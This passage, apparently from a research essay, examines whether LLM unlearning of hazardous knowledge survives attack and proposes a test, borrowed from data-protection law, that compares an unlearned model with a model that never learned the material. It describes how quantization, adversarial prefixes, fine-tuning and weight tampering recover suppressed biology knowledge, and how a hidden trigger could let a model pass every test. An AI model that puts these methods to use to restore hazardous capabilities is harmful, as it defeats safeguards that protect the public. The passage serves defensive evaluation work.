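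*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first drew attention to the problem that compressing a model can restore knowledge it had seemingly unlearned. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives figures for MUSE-News, a benchmark in which models unlearn news articles. At full precision, the unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge on average. After compression to four bits, they had about 54%.

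Rounding can't add knowledge to a model, so an increase like this is direct evidence of suppression. The figures are for news articles, and the effect may be smaller for unlearning methods that change the weights more. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* therefore proposes making larger changes to selected weights as a defence. A developer that publishes weights should still test the compressed versions people are likely to run, as well as the file it releases.

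### Prompting

Prompting requires the least access and is the test on which unlearned models do best. Li and colleagues' automated search for a jailbreak failed against RMU. RMU disrupts the activations once the model has processed hazardous text, so Łucki and colleagues modified the search to put the adversarial text before the question instead of after it. They optimised their prefixes on only six questions and raised the score on the whole biology set from 29.9% to 53.9%.

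Finding such a prefix requires the weights, but anyone can use it without them. Someone who steals the weights of a commercial model, or has a published copy of the model, could pass a working prefix on to ordinary customers, which would be a chain of means.

A higher score didn't always mean usable answers. With some of the best prefixes, the model picked the right letter but couldn't hold a conversation, while with others it conversed normally but was often wrong and overconfident. Neither would be much use to an attacker who couldn't check the answers.

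The newest defences can resist prompts but remain vulnerable to retraining. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method withstood four kinds of attack available to API users, including reworded questions and jailbreaks, in tests with invented authors. The method performed worse when an attacker could fine-tune the model on the original forget data. This weakness may be acceptable for an API that doesn't offer fine-tuning, if the developer claims only to have suppressed the knowledge.

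### Using weight attacks to predict prompt attacks

Nobody can try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated whether attacks on a model's weights could indicate how well it would resist prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

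They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, kept eight versions from each, and added one model that other researchers had published. They then ran 11 attacks on each of the 65 models, five using prompts and six tampering with the activations or weights. The table shows the best version for some of the methods. The conversation score, from the MT-Bench benchmark, indicates how well the model still writes.

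| Method | WMDP biology, no attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

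The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Only Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which its developers designed to withstand fine-tuning, mostly withstood the attacks. But the TAR model could hardly write fluently, so its resistance has little practical value.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed its own prompt attack, which it didn't share with co-authors from other organisations. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the models.

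If fine-tuning recovers nothing from a model, prompts probably won't either, but fine-tuning can recover knowledge that prompts don't. Fine-tuning brought the circuit-breaking model back to 66%, while the best prompt attack reached only 28%. Treating the higher figure as the risk from API customers would be cautious in the same way as the EDPB's simplified approach, and could similarly lead an evaluator to reject a claim that is true for those customers. The fine-tuning figure isn't a guaranteed upper limit, because the Institute's attack recovered more than fine-tuning did on five of the 65 models. All 65 came from the same original model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

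### Models trained on filtered data

The models in these experiments had all learned the knowledge before someone tried to remove it, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had learned little of it. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models in four runs. Two runs changed all the weights, and two used LoRA, a technique that needs less computing power and trains a small set of added weights. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand.

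The most telling comparison came from fine-tuning the models on harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of the hazardous topics. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept the models from learning it.

The effects of filtering didn't last nearly as long in another experiment. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about a billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. In one version, they also interrupted training every 50 steps to push the model away from some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

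| How the researchers kept medicine out of the largest model | Fine-tuning needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million tokens |

With suppression during training, restoring the removed knowledge took about 20 times as much fine-tuning. RMU added little to the amount needed. Suppression's advantage over filtering was threefold in the smallest model and grew with model size. Suppression did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep, but much less than to its knowledge of medicine, which they wanted to remove.

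Even 2.09 million tokens is less than 1% of what the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. Training on that many tokens would take about seven minutes at the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, which was on a model nearly seven times as large. However, the two results aren't directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the words of medical papers, and a model may get better at this by picking up their style and vocabulary before it learns many more facts. *Deep Ignorance* measured correct answers to questions. A developer who says that a filtered model resists fine-tuning therefore also has to specify how they measured recovery.

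### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering requires checking the whole training collection and training the model from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get the same resistance with less work. They first tested whether it was enough for a model's outputs to match those of a model that had never learned the material. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were practically the same. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

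No test of outputs could have distinguished these two models, even though one still had traces of Korean in its weights. This is the clearest reason to test a removal claim on the weights when attackers may have access to them.

Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never been trained on any. This suggested that knowledge could be removed by applying an ordinary unlearning method to a model and then training a fresh one to copy its outputs, a process called distillation. The new model learns the behaviour that remains in the old model's outputs, but not the knowledge that unlearning only suppressed.

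Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and using distillation to repair it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · *N*

θ stands for the weights, *N* for random noise and β for the strength of the noise. If α is 0, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, the model starts again from random weights. Higher values of α slowed relearning, but repairing the model then took more computing. At its strongest, the method made the model as resistant to relearning as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60 to 80% of the computing.

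That result comes from small models and artificial tasks, such as forgetting Korean or forgetting multiplication while keeping addition. Lee and colleagues tried several fine-tuning rates and reported the most successful attack, but their attacks lasted at most 500 steps, a twentieth of the number in *Deep Ignorance*. On WMDP, with a version of Google's Gemma 2, the method slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they repaired this model too briefly, using text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. Distillation is a promising way to remove knowledge, but nobody has yet shown that it withstands a long attack on a large model.

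### The defences of 2026

Most recent defences still modify a finished model, and they tend to delay relearning rather than prevent it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a further stage of training after unlearning, which slightly reduces general ability. Attackers recovered less knowledge from the treated models than from untreated ones, even when they could change all the weights, but they still recovered more as they used more of the forgotten data.

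Another approach is to find weights that can change slightly without much effect on the model's behaviour. Shankar and colleagues explain that NPO leaves a model in a state where a small change to the weights, such as one made by a relearning attack, is enough to undo the unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the model against the worst changes of a given size. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, its resistance also declined considerably under stronger attacks.

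Such a decline can be sudden. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports an example involving a behaviour instead of knowledge. One model showed the unwanted behaviour in 2 to 3% of cases after an attacker retrained it on ten examples, and in 88% after 25 examples.

Low recovery after retraining can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points on the WMDP questions, and a newer variant of RMU regained 30. Some versions regained almost nothing because unlearning had either ruined the whole model or barely changed it. Testers therefore need to check a model's general abilities, and whether unlearning had any effect, before they conclude that it resists relearning.

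### What an untried attack leaves unknown

If a model withstands 20 different attacks, testers cannot use that result to calculate how likely a new kind of attack is to succeed. They can make such a calculation for repeated samples from the same prompt, but for attacks it would require the 20 to be a random selection from all possible ones. In reality, testers use the attacks they know, and developers design their defences with the same attacks in mind.

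Small changes to known attacks have already overturned several good results. Moving the adversarial text to the front of the prompt did so for RMU. RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful text, was meant to make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and recovered as much from the RepNoise model as from the original. They also note that TAR's own developers found it vulnerable to techniques like LoRA.

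Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their defence against relearning but not against jailbreaks or compression, and they warn that people may put too much trust in unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety. For a published model, resistance to relearning would not be enough to support a claim of removal, because anyone who can retrain the weights can also compress them.

Testers can reduce the uncertainty by varying their attacks. In Che and colleagues' experiments, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests that running many similar attacks adds little. Testers can also bring in outsiders whose attacks the developer hasn't seen, as Che and colleagues did with the AI Security Institute. Finally, they can hide known facts in a model and check that their attacks recover them, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays.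 If the attacks fail to recover facts that are certainly there, their failure to recover the hazardous knowledge is weak evidence that it was removed.

Some attacks may be impossible to find by searching. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) cites work by Shang and colleagues in which unlearning appeared to succeed, but the knowledge came back when the prompt contained a specific trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger are very unlikely to find it by chance. At present, they could probably still recover the knowledge by fine-tuning, because unlearned models resist it poorly. If developers learned to make models highly resistant to fine-tuning, a model with a secret trigger could pass every test described here. Evaluators would then have to examine how the developer trained the model as well as attack it, as the EDPB already expects when a developer claims that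 a model is anonymous.

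## Separating what the model kept from what the attacker supplied

If testers fine-tune an unlearned model on virology papers and it then answers questions about dangerous viruses, the knowledge may still have been in the weights, or the model may have learned it from the papers. Only knowledge that was already in the weights counts against a claim of removal. Data protection law has a similar problem when someone infers a fact about a person from published data, because they may have relied on general knowledge rather than the data.

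### The legal comparison with and without a record

Under the EDPB's No Inference criterion, an inference counts against a dataset only if it relies on that dataset. Ideally, the assessor traces how someone made the inference. If software produced it and nobody can follow the steps, the assessor can compare two versions of the published data.

*D* stands for the original records and *A* for the anonymisation process, so the published data is *A*(*D*). *D′* is a copy of the records without anything about one person, whom the EDPB calls John Smith. The assessor runs the same process on the copy to get *A*(*D′*), then tries to draw the inference from each version. If the assessor can draw it equally well from *A*(*D′*), it can't depend on John's record, but if only *A*(*D*) supports it, it does, and the published data relates to him.

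If a hospital studies 1,000 smokers, including John, and publishes that 300 have lung disease, anyone who knows that John smokes can infer a 30% chance that he is ill. If he is one of the 300, leaving him out of the study would give 299 out of 999, or 29.9%, which is almost the same. The inference is about smokers in general, so it doesn't count as a disclosure about John.

Now suppose the hospital also publishes the results by village, and John is the only participant from his village. *A*(*D*) lists one participant there, with lung disease, while *A*(*D′*) lists none. Someone who knows that John took part can be certain of his illness from *A*(*D*) but not from *A*(*D′*), so the village table fails the test.

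The EDPB looks for a significant difference in what someone would believe, one that could lead them to act differently. Differential privacy uses a similar comparison but limits the difference for every record at once.

If an organisation has published only totals and deleted the original records, it can't make the comparison. It can instead show that someone could have drawn the inference from general knowledge or from facts about the population. This creates a rebuttable presumption that the inference didn't rely on the data.

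### The same attack on a model that never learned the knowledge

For a language model, the counterpart of *A*(*D′*) is a model that never learned the hazardous knowledge. Its result under the same attack is the counterfactual baseline. The assessor attacks this model and the model under test with the same material and amount of training, scores them the same way, and counts only the difference between their results as evidence against the removal claim. This use of the legal comparison is a proposal, but some researchers already test unlearning with a similar comparison.

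Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, used it to find out which measures of forgetting are reliable. They worked with a small Llama model and a dataset about invented authors, a tenth of which the model had to forget. They then trained the unlearned models on the forgotten part again, and did the same with a model that had never seen it. For each measure, they calculated:

ratio = change in the model that never saw the data / change in the unlearned model

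A ratio of 1 means that the unlearned model learned the material no faster than a model that had never seen it. The researchers capped the ratio at 1 and excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness. The score was only 0.48 on a common measure of how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Many of the models had seemed to forget the material but relearned it faster than the comparison model learned it.

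*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same test to models that process images as well as text, and gives both models the same training budget. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the size of that budget matters. They tried several ways of keeping biology out of a model with 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia, then fine-tuned each version on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

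| How the researchers kept biology out | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to certain weights during training, then deleting them | 92 million tokens |

The filtered versions indicate how much text a model needs to learn biology from the attack alone. The RMU version needed about a seventh as much as the most strictly filtered one, so it had probably kept a good deal of its biology knowledge. But all the versions had caught up after 92 million tokens, and a tester who compared them only then would have missed this difference. Testers should therefore record the results throughout the attack.

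The two filtered versions also differ from each other, because articles on medicine and chemistry contain some biology. A comparison model can still learn material that its filter misses.

### Tests that may teach the answers

Feng and colleagues argue that existing tests often can't distinguish knowledge that a model kept from knowledge that the test introduced. They wrote a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions called TOFU-MCQ, with ten questions for each of the 200 invented authors in a dataset called TOFU. One of their experiments used Phi-1.5, a model that couldn't have known the answers because it came out before TOFU existed.

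Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 questions about invented authors and tested it on others. Learning facts about one invented author shouldn't help with questions about another, yet accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations, meaning patterns in the dataset that help a model pick the right answer even if it hasn't learned the fact. For example, the correct option might usually be the most detailed. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could wrongly conclude that the unlearning had failed.

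How much the experiment proves depends on how the researchers divided the questions. If they put some of an author's ten questions in the training set and others in the test set, the model may have learned something useful about that author.

Another experiment showed that a test can miss knowledge that is still there. Feng and colleagues made one model unlearn hazardous biology using NPO and multiple-choice questions, and another using RMU and full documents. They then retrained each on material that was meant to stay in the model, once as questions and once as documents. The models tended to need fewer samples to relearn when the format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model may therefore choose the wrong format and underestimate how much knowledge remains. But the two models also differed in unlearning method, so format may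 not explain the whole effect.

### How much knowledge fits into a prompt

Prompts can introduce information too. Łucki and colleagues used a 100-token adversarial prefix that raised an RMU model's WMDP biology score to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the prefix may have contained the answers, and they compare the information needed to answer the questions with the amount the prefix could hold. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so choosing one of four options takes two bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token can carry about 15 bits.

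needed: 1,300 questions × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

available: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The first figure is too high because it treats lucky guesses as information. By the same formula, a model that guesses at random and gets 25% right would need 650 bits, when it actually needs none. A better estimate starts from the two bits of uncertainty about each question and subtracts the uncertainty that remains. If the model is right 55% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, it picks each wrong option 15% of the time:

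information per question = 2 − [0.55 · log₂(1/0.55) + 3 · 0.15 · log₂(1/0.15)] ≈ 0.29 bits

information for 1,300 questions ≈ 380 bits

This corrected estimate isn't in the paper. It means the prefix could hold almost four times the necessary information, so the suspicion becomes more plausible, judging by capacity alone.

The prefix has room for all the test answers, but it could supply them only if the search had put them there. Łucki and colleagues searched for their prefix using six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The search also used the original model's activations on those questions as a guide, which may have added information. Nobody gave the search the answers to the rest of the test. Even if the prefix had encoded them, nobody had trained the model to decode them.

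As a control, Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to those particular questions. They used seven of the questions to search for a prefix that worked on the overfitted model. When they gave this prefix to the model from before the overfitting, its accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge.

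Unlike Łucki and colleagues' search, the control's search used an overfitted model that had been trained on the test answers, so some of them could have leaked through the search. The Llama model that received the prefix had also never gone through unlearning, so the prefix may just have helped it use knowledge it already had. Repeating the search on a model that was never trained on the subject would be a better control.

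The *Deep Ignorance* attack on activations came close to this, because it raised the multiple-choice scores of filtered models that had learned little of the subject. So the suspicion is reasonable, even if the bit count doesn't confirm it for this prefix.

### Letters, written answers and two principles

Another result from Feng and colleagues supports the suspicion better. With Łucki and colleagues' prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9% when testers took its most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3% when they judged the answer it wrote out. Similarly, fine-tuning attacks largely restored accuracy when it was measured by choice of letter, but restored much less when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially in NPO models.

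Feng and colleagues also used the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If the ratio is above 1, the prompt is shorter than the text, so the model probably supplied part of the text. For each WMDP question, they searched for a short string that would make the model write the correct answer when added to the question.

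| Model | Median ratio for biology | Median ratio for chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| After RMU | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| After NPO on biology | 1.58 | 1.57 |

For an answer of ten tokens, a ratio of 2.5 means the string had four tokens, and a ratio of 1.25 means it had eight. RMU made biology knowledge harder to extract without affecting chemistry, which nobody had tried to remove. Feng and colleagues treat a high ratio as strong evidence that the information is present and a low one as inconclusive. But the question also gives the model information, so even a ratio above 1 would be more informative if testers compared it with the ratio for a model that never learned the subject.

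They propose two principles for future tests. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible. Testers would work within an "injection budget" and disclose it. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should reflect how people will use the model, including for free-form writing. Testers would report results for several formats side by side.

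The second principle fits the translated legal test well, because an attacker needs an answer they can act on, and a multiple-choice letter doesn't provide one. The first principle is harder to combine with a realistic attacker, who will supply as much information as they can get. Limiting how much information testers inject makes the result easier to attribute to the model, but also weakens the attack. With a counterfactual baseline, testers can run their strongest attack and subtract what the comparison model learned from it.

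### Calculating net recovery

A tool for testing synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) already makes this subtraction. In *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022) divide the real records into two groups and generate the synthetic data from only one of them. They then use the synthetic data to guess facts about people in both groups. Correct guesses about the group they left out must come from patterns in the population, so they count only the extra success with the group they used as a privacy risk.

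The same formula works for a model:

net recovery = (*t* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Here *t* is the share of items that the attack recovers from the tested model, and *b* is the share that it recovers from the comparison model. Suppose the attack brings the tested model to 62% and the comparison model to 40%:

net recovery = (0.62 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 37%

The tested model therefore had 37% of the knowledge that the comparison model still lacked after the attack. If both models guess at random on questions they can't answer, the result is the same as without guessing, because guessing shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

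Testers should also attack the original model. If the original reaches 64%, the unlearned model has kept (62 − 40) / (64 − 40), or about 92%, of its advantage over the comparison model. This figure better measures how little the unlearning achieved. If the original does no better than the comparison model, the attack is too weak to reveal anything. Giomi and colleagues similarly discard an attack that does no better than random guessing, so that nobody mistakes the failure of a badly designed attack for evidence of safety.

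They also report the margin of error, which can be large. With 1,000 questions, the difference of 22 percentage points in the example has a margin of about 4 points either way at 95% confidence. With 50 questions, the margin is about 19 points, so the true difference could be as small as 3 points.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports the rise in a model's score during an attack, which is different from net recovery. Xiao and colleagues point out that such rises are hard to compare between models that start from different scores. A model that goes from 25% to 50% rises much more than one that goes from 40% to 50%, but the attacker ends up with the same score from either. With a baseline of 45%, both have a net recovery of 9%.

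An average can also hide differences between items. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns that an unlearned model may be about as accurate as a retrained one and still treat individual samples differently. Suppose the attack recovers 30 out of 100 procedures from each model, so the net recovery is zero. The tested model might still produce one procedure in nine out of ten runs, while the comparison model never produces it. That procedure should still count as recovered. Testers therefore need to compare the models item by item, over several runs.

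Tests of what the model kept also have to leave out items that the attack supplied directly. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) makes this distinction, concluding that a relearning attack on one forgotten topic recovered little beyond the facts in the attack's training set.

### When no clean comparison model exists

Most evaluators won't have the perfect comparison model, which is a version retrained without the data. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) notes that such a model isn't available in practice, and Dorna and colleagues avoided relying on one when they tuned their unlearning methods. Evaluators can use several substitutes, each with its own errors.

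An evaluator can use someone else's model for comparison. *Deep Ignorance* released filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, partly so that others could study the effect of leaving out data. Running the attack on the filtered version gives an estimate of how much knowledge the attack supplies. The estimate is most accurate if the tested model is about as capable as the filtered one. A much more capable model would probably learn more from the same texts, so the baseline would be too low and the estimate of net recovery too high, to the developer's disadvantage.

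Based on Giomi and colleagues' method, testers could use control questions instead of a control model. These questions would cover findings that scientists published after the developer collected the training data, and would match the original questions in subject and difficulty. Any improvement on the control questions must come from the attack or from reasoning. If the attack brings the model to 60% on the removed knowledge and 35% on the control questions, the net recovery is (0.60 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 38%. Deeb and Roger's test on independent facts also works without a second model that never learned those facts.

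It may also be possible to measure how much the model absorbed during the attack. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, ask whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. They measure how badly the model predicts each training answer just before it trains on that answer, and compare this with how well the finished model predicts new ones:

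excess description length = Σ log₂(1/*p*ᵢ) − *n* · *L*

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th correct answer before training on it, *n* is the number of training examples, and *L* is the average number of bits the finished model needs for a new answer.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits per question. Both train on 100 questions and end up giving the correct answer a probability of 90%, a loss of 0.15 bits. One reaches that level after five questions and has absorbed about 9 bits from the training data (5 × 1.85). The other improves steadily through all 100 and has absorbed about 92 bits. The first probably had most of the ability already. But Donoway and colleagues point out that a model may also improve quickly because it has learned the answer format. Their paper supports the measure with proofs and simplified models, so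 the measure isn't yet an established test for unlearning.

If none of these substitutes is available, the evaluator can adapt the EDPB's fallback by counting every answer the attack recovers against the developer, unless the developer shows that the answer was in the attack's own material or follows from general knowledge. A critic could rebut the developer's explanation by getting the same answer from the model without that material.

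### Knowledge the attacker brings along

Subtracting the baseline still takes into account what the attacker knows, because they have the same additional information in both versions of the legal comparison. In the hospital example, the attacker had to know that John took part in the study, but the village table still failed the test because this knowledge alone didn't reveal his illness. The EDPB specifically mentions people who prompt an AI model with additional information to get something new about a person.

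Similarly, suppose an attacker has nine steps of a ten-step procedure and the tested model supplies the tenth. If the comparison model can't supply it when given the same nine steps, the tenth step counts fully against the tested model. Dismissing the result because the attacker already had most of the procedure would misapply the test.

An attack that works equally well on both models is a harder case. In the illustrative figures below, fine-tuning on a large collection of dangerous papers produces the same high score whether or not the model ever learned the subject.

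| Attack | Tested model | Comparison model | Net recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 27% | 26% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning on a few related texts | 62% | 40% | 37% |
| Fine-tuning on a large collection of dangerous papers | 80% | 80% | 0% |

In the last row, the claim of removal still holds, but the attacker now has a model that can explain the papers and answer questions about them. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could similarly use biology abstracts that researchers put in the prompt. Net recovery also excludes anything that both models can work out from general science.

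Evaluators should therefore report both the net recovery, to judge the removal claim, and the tested model's total score after the attack, to judge the danger. They should compare the total with what an attacker who has the dangerous papers could do by reading them without a model or by fine-tuning another model that is already public. The release adds to the danger to the extent that the attacker does better with the new model than with those alternatives.

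## Setting the pass mark and recording a verdict

A net recovery of 37% plainly defeats a claim of removal, but an assessor also needs a rule for a net recovery of 2% or one recovered procedure out of forty. The general legal standard has no numerical threshold. The EDPB asks that the likelihood of identification be insignificant in reality, and the ICO asks that it be sufficiently remote. Regulators responsible for particular kinds of data have had to be more precise.

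### The 9% threshold for clinical trial reports

The EU's drug regulator publishes companies' reports on their clinical trials once the companies have anonymised them. In its 2016 guidance, the European Medicines Agency advised companies to set the acceptable risk of re-identification at 0.09, or 9%. A company could choose another threshold if it justified the choice. The simplest way to calculate the risk is:

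risk for one patient = 1 / number of patients with the same identifying details

Suppose 11 patients in a trial share a sex, an age group and a country. Someone who knows that a particular woman with these details took part has one chance in 11, or about 9%, of picking her record. Health Canada's *Draft Guidance Document* encourages the same threshold, which it equates with a group of 11.

The European agency advises companies to apply the threshold to the patient most at risk of being re-identified. If 1,000 patients are in groups of 50 and one more patient is unique, the average risk is 2.1%, but the data fails because the unique patient's risk is 100%.

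Health Canada multiplies the risk in the data by a context risk, which is lower when a small, selected group receives the data. For publication, it assumes the context risk can't be reduced, so the data has to meet the threshold without access controls. The same applies to a model with open weights.

The calculation still leaves room for judgement. Health Canada lets a company count only the patients in one trial or, at the other extreme, all patients in a geographic area. If three patients in the trial match a description and 200 in the area do, the risk is 33% for an attacker who knows the person took part and 0.5% for one who doesn't. Many companies have avoided the calculation. According to Parexel, a contractor for drug companies, only one of the 11 procedures the agency published in 2021 used a quantitative approach.

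The 9% threshold limits how sure an attacker can be of a match, not the share of attacks that may succeed. Someone who guesses a name for each of 1,000 records might get 90 right but wouldn't know which 90. The same figure gives much less protection if the attacker can check the answers. If a model has a 9% chance on each try of writing a working program for breaking into a computer, 11 independent tries have a 65% chance of producing at least one, and the attacker will recognise it when it runs. Assessors therefore shouldn't copy the 9% threshold for models.

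### The thresholds for Google's search data

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on competition between large online platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised data about what people search for. Google's first version of the data removed 90 to 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and rivals showed little interest in it. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a decision specifying how Google must anonymise the data.

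Ted, a privacy consultant whom the Commission paid for advice, describes the method in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. Google first separates each person's queries from one another. It then deletes the longest 5% of queries in each language and any query containing a word or name that fewer than 50 people searched for in the past year. Finally, if fewer than 1,000 signed-in users share a record's location, device type and language, Google must make the location less precise or delete the record. The Commission says that 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000, while Ted gives 25,000.

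A group of 1,000 is about 90 times as large as a group of 11, and Tech Policy Press' *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* calls the same threshold conservative. But it covers only the location, device and language. The words of a query can still point to the person who typed them, so the Commission's team also needed a standard for the dataset as a whole. It decided that the technical measures would fall short if any of these were true:

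- An attacker who chooses a person has a significant chance of finding some of that person's searches, with high certainty.
- An attacker who chooses a random search has a significant chance of identifying who made it, with high certainty.
- An attacker can identify a large number of people, with high certainty and fairly simple methods.

A few identifiable records don't breach this standard, but Google looked for such records. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* reports that Google's team identified individual users within two hours in data anonymised under the draft measures. Ted objects that the team used more resources than a real recipient would, ignored the contractual restrictions and didn't verify most of its matches. Both sides may be right about what they measured, because Google tested the worst cases and the Commission's team tested typical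 ones.

The Commission can tolerate a few exceptions because recipients must keep the data in a separate environment, may not try to identify anyone and must pass independent audits. Talus (2026), writing about the draft as the EDPB's chair, accepted that contracts could deal with the risk left after the technical measures, provided the overall risk was insignificant in practice. Talus also warned that the measures might not be sufficient in other cases. A developer who offers a model through an API could argue for a similar combination of technical measures and contracts, although ordinary terms of service are much weaker than audited restrictions. Someone who publishes weights can't make that argument, because nobody audits the people who download them.

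Google has appealed the decision, which it says forces it to share people's search history without sufficient anonymisation (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

### When one success is enough

The EDPB's draft doesn't allow such exceptions for an ordinary anonymous dataset, because the claim fails if a technique reliably identifies even one person. A correct guess doesn't count if the attacker can't tell it from the wrong ones, as in the salary example.

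Both parts of the rule matter for multiple-choice scores. A model that picks answers at random on 1,000 four-option questions will get about 250 right. None of these answers is a recovery, because nobody can tell them from the 750 wrong ones. But a model that retains the answers to ten questions and picks at random on the rest will score about 25.8% on average. This score is indistinguishable from chance, which alone moves the result by up to 2.7 percentage points either way in 95% of tests. If those ten questions concern ten dangerous facts, each one is enough for the model to fail.

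An average score can't establish that a model passes. Testers can ask each four-option question ten times with the options in a different order. A model that guesses afresh each time has a chance of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, of getting a particular question right every time. Across 1,000 questions, the chance that this happens even once is about 0.1%. But a model with a fixed habit, such as always picking the longest answer, can get a question right every time without knowing the subject, so testers should also ask for written answers and give the same questions to a model that never learned the subject.

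They should also check whether the model's confidence reveals which answers are right. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to its answer on 50 questions, gets 45 of these right and guesses on the other 950. Its overall score is about 28%, which looks harmless. An attacker who can see the probabilities would ignore the 950 guesses and have 45 correct answers among 50. The exception for lucky guesses no longer applies, just as it doesn't apply to a program that the attacker can run.

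### What failed attacks can prove

If every attack fails, the testers still can't conclude that the chance of success is zero. Suppose each trial succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run of failures at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

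The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is below 9% after 32 failures and about 1% after 300.

Many people may attack the same model, and the formula for repeated samples also gives the chance that at least one of them succeeds. The table shows this chance for 1,000 independent attackers when *p* is at its upper bound.

| Trials, all failed | Upper bound for one attacker | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
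|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

Even after a thousand failed trials, the chance that at least one of a thousand attackers succeeds could be as high as 95%, though it may be far lower.

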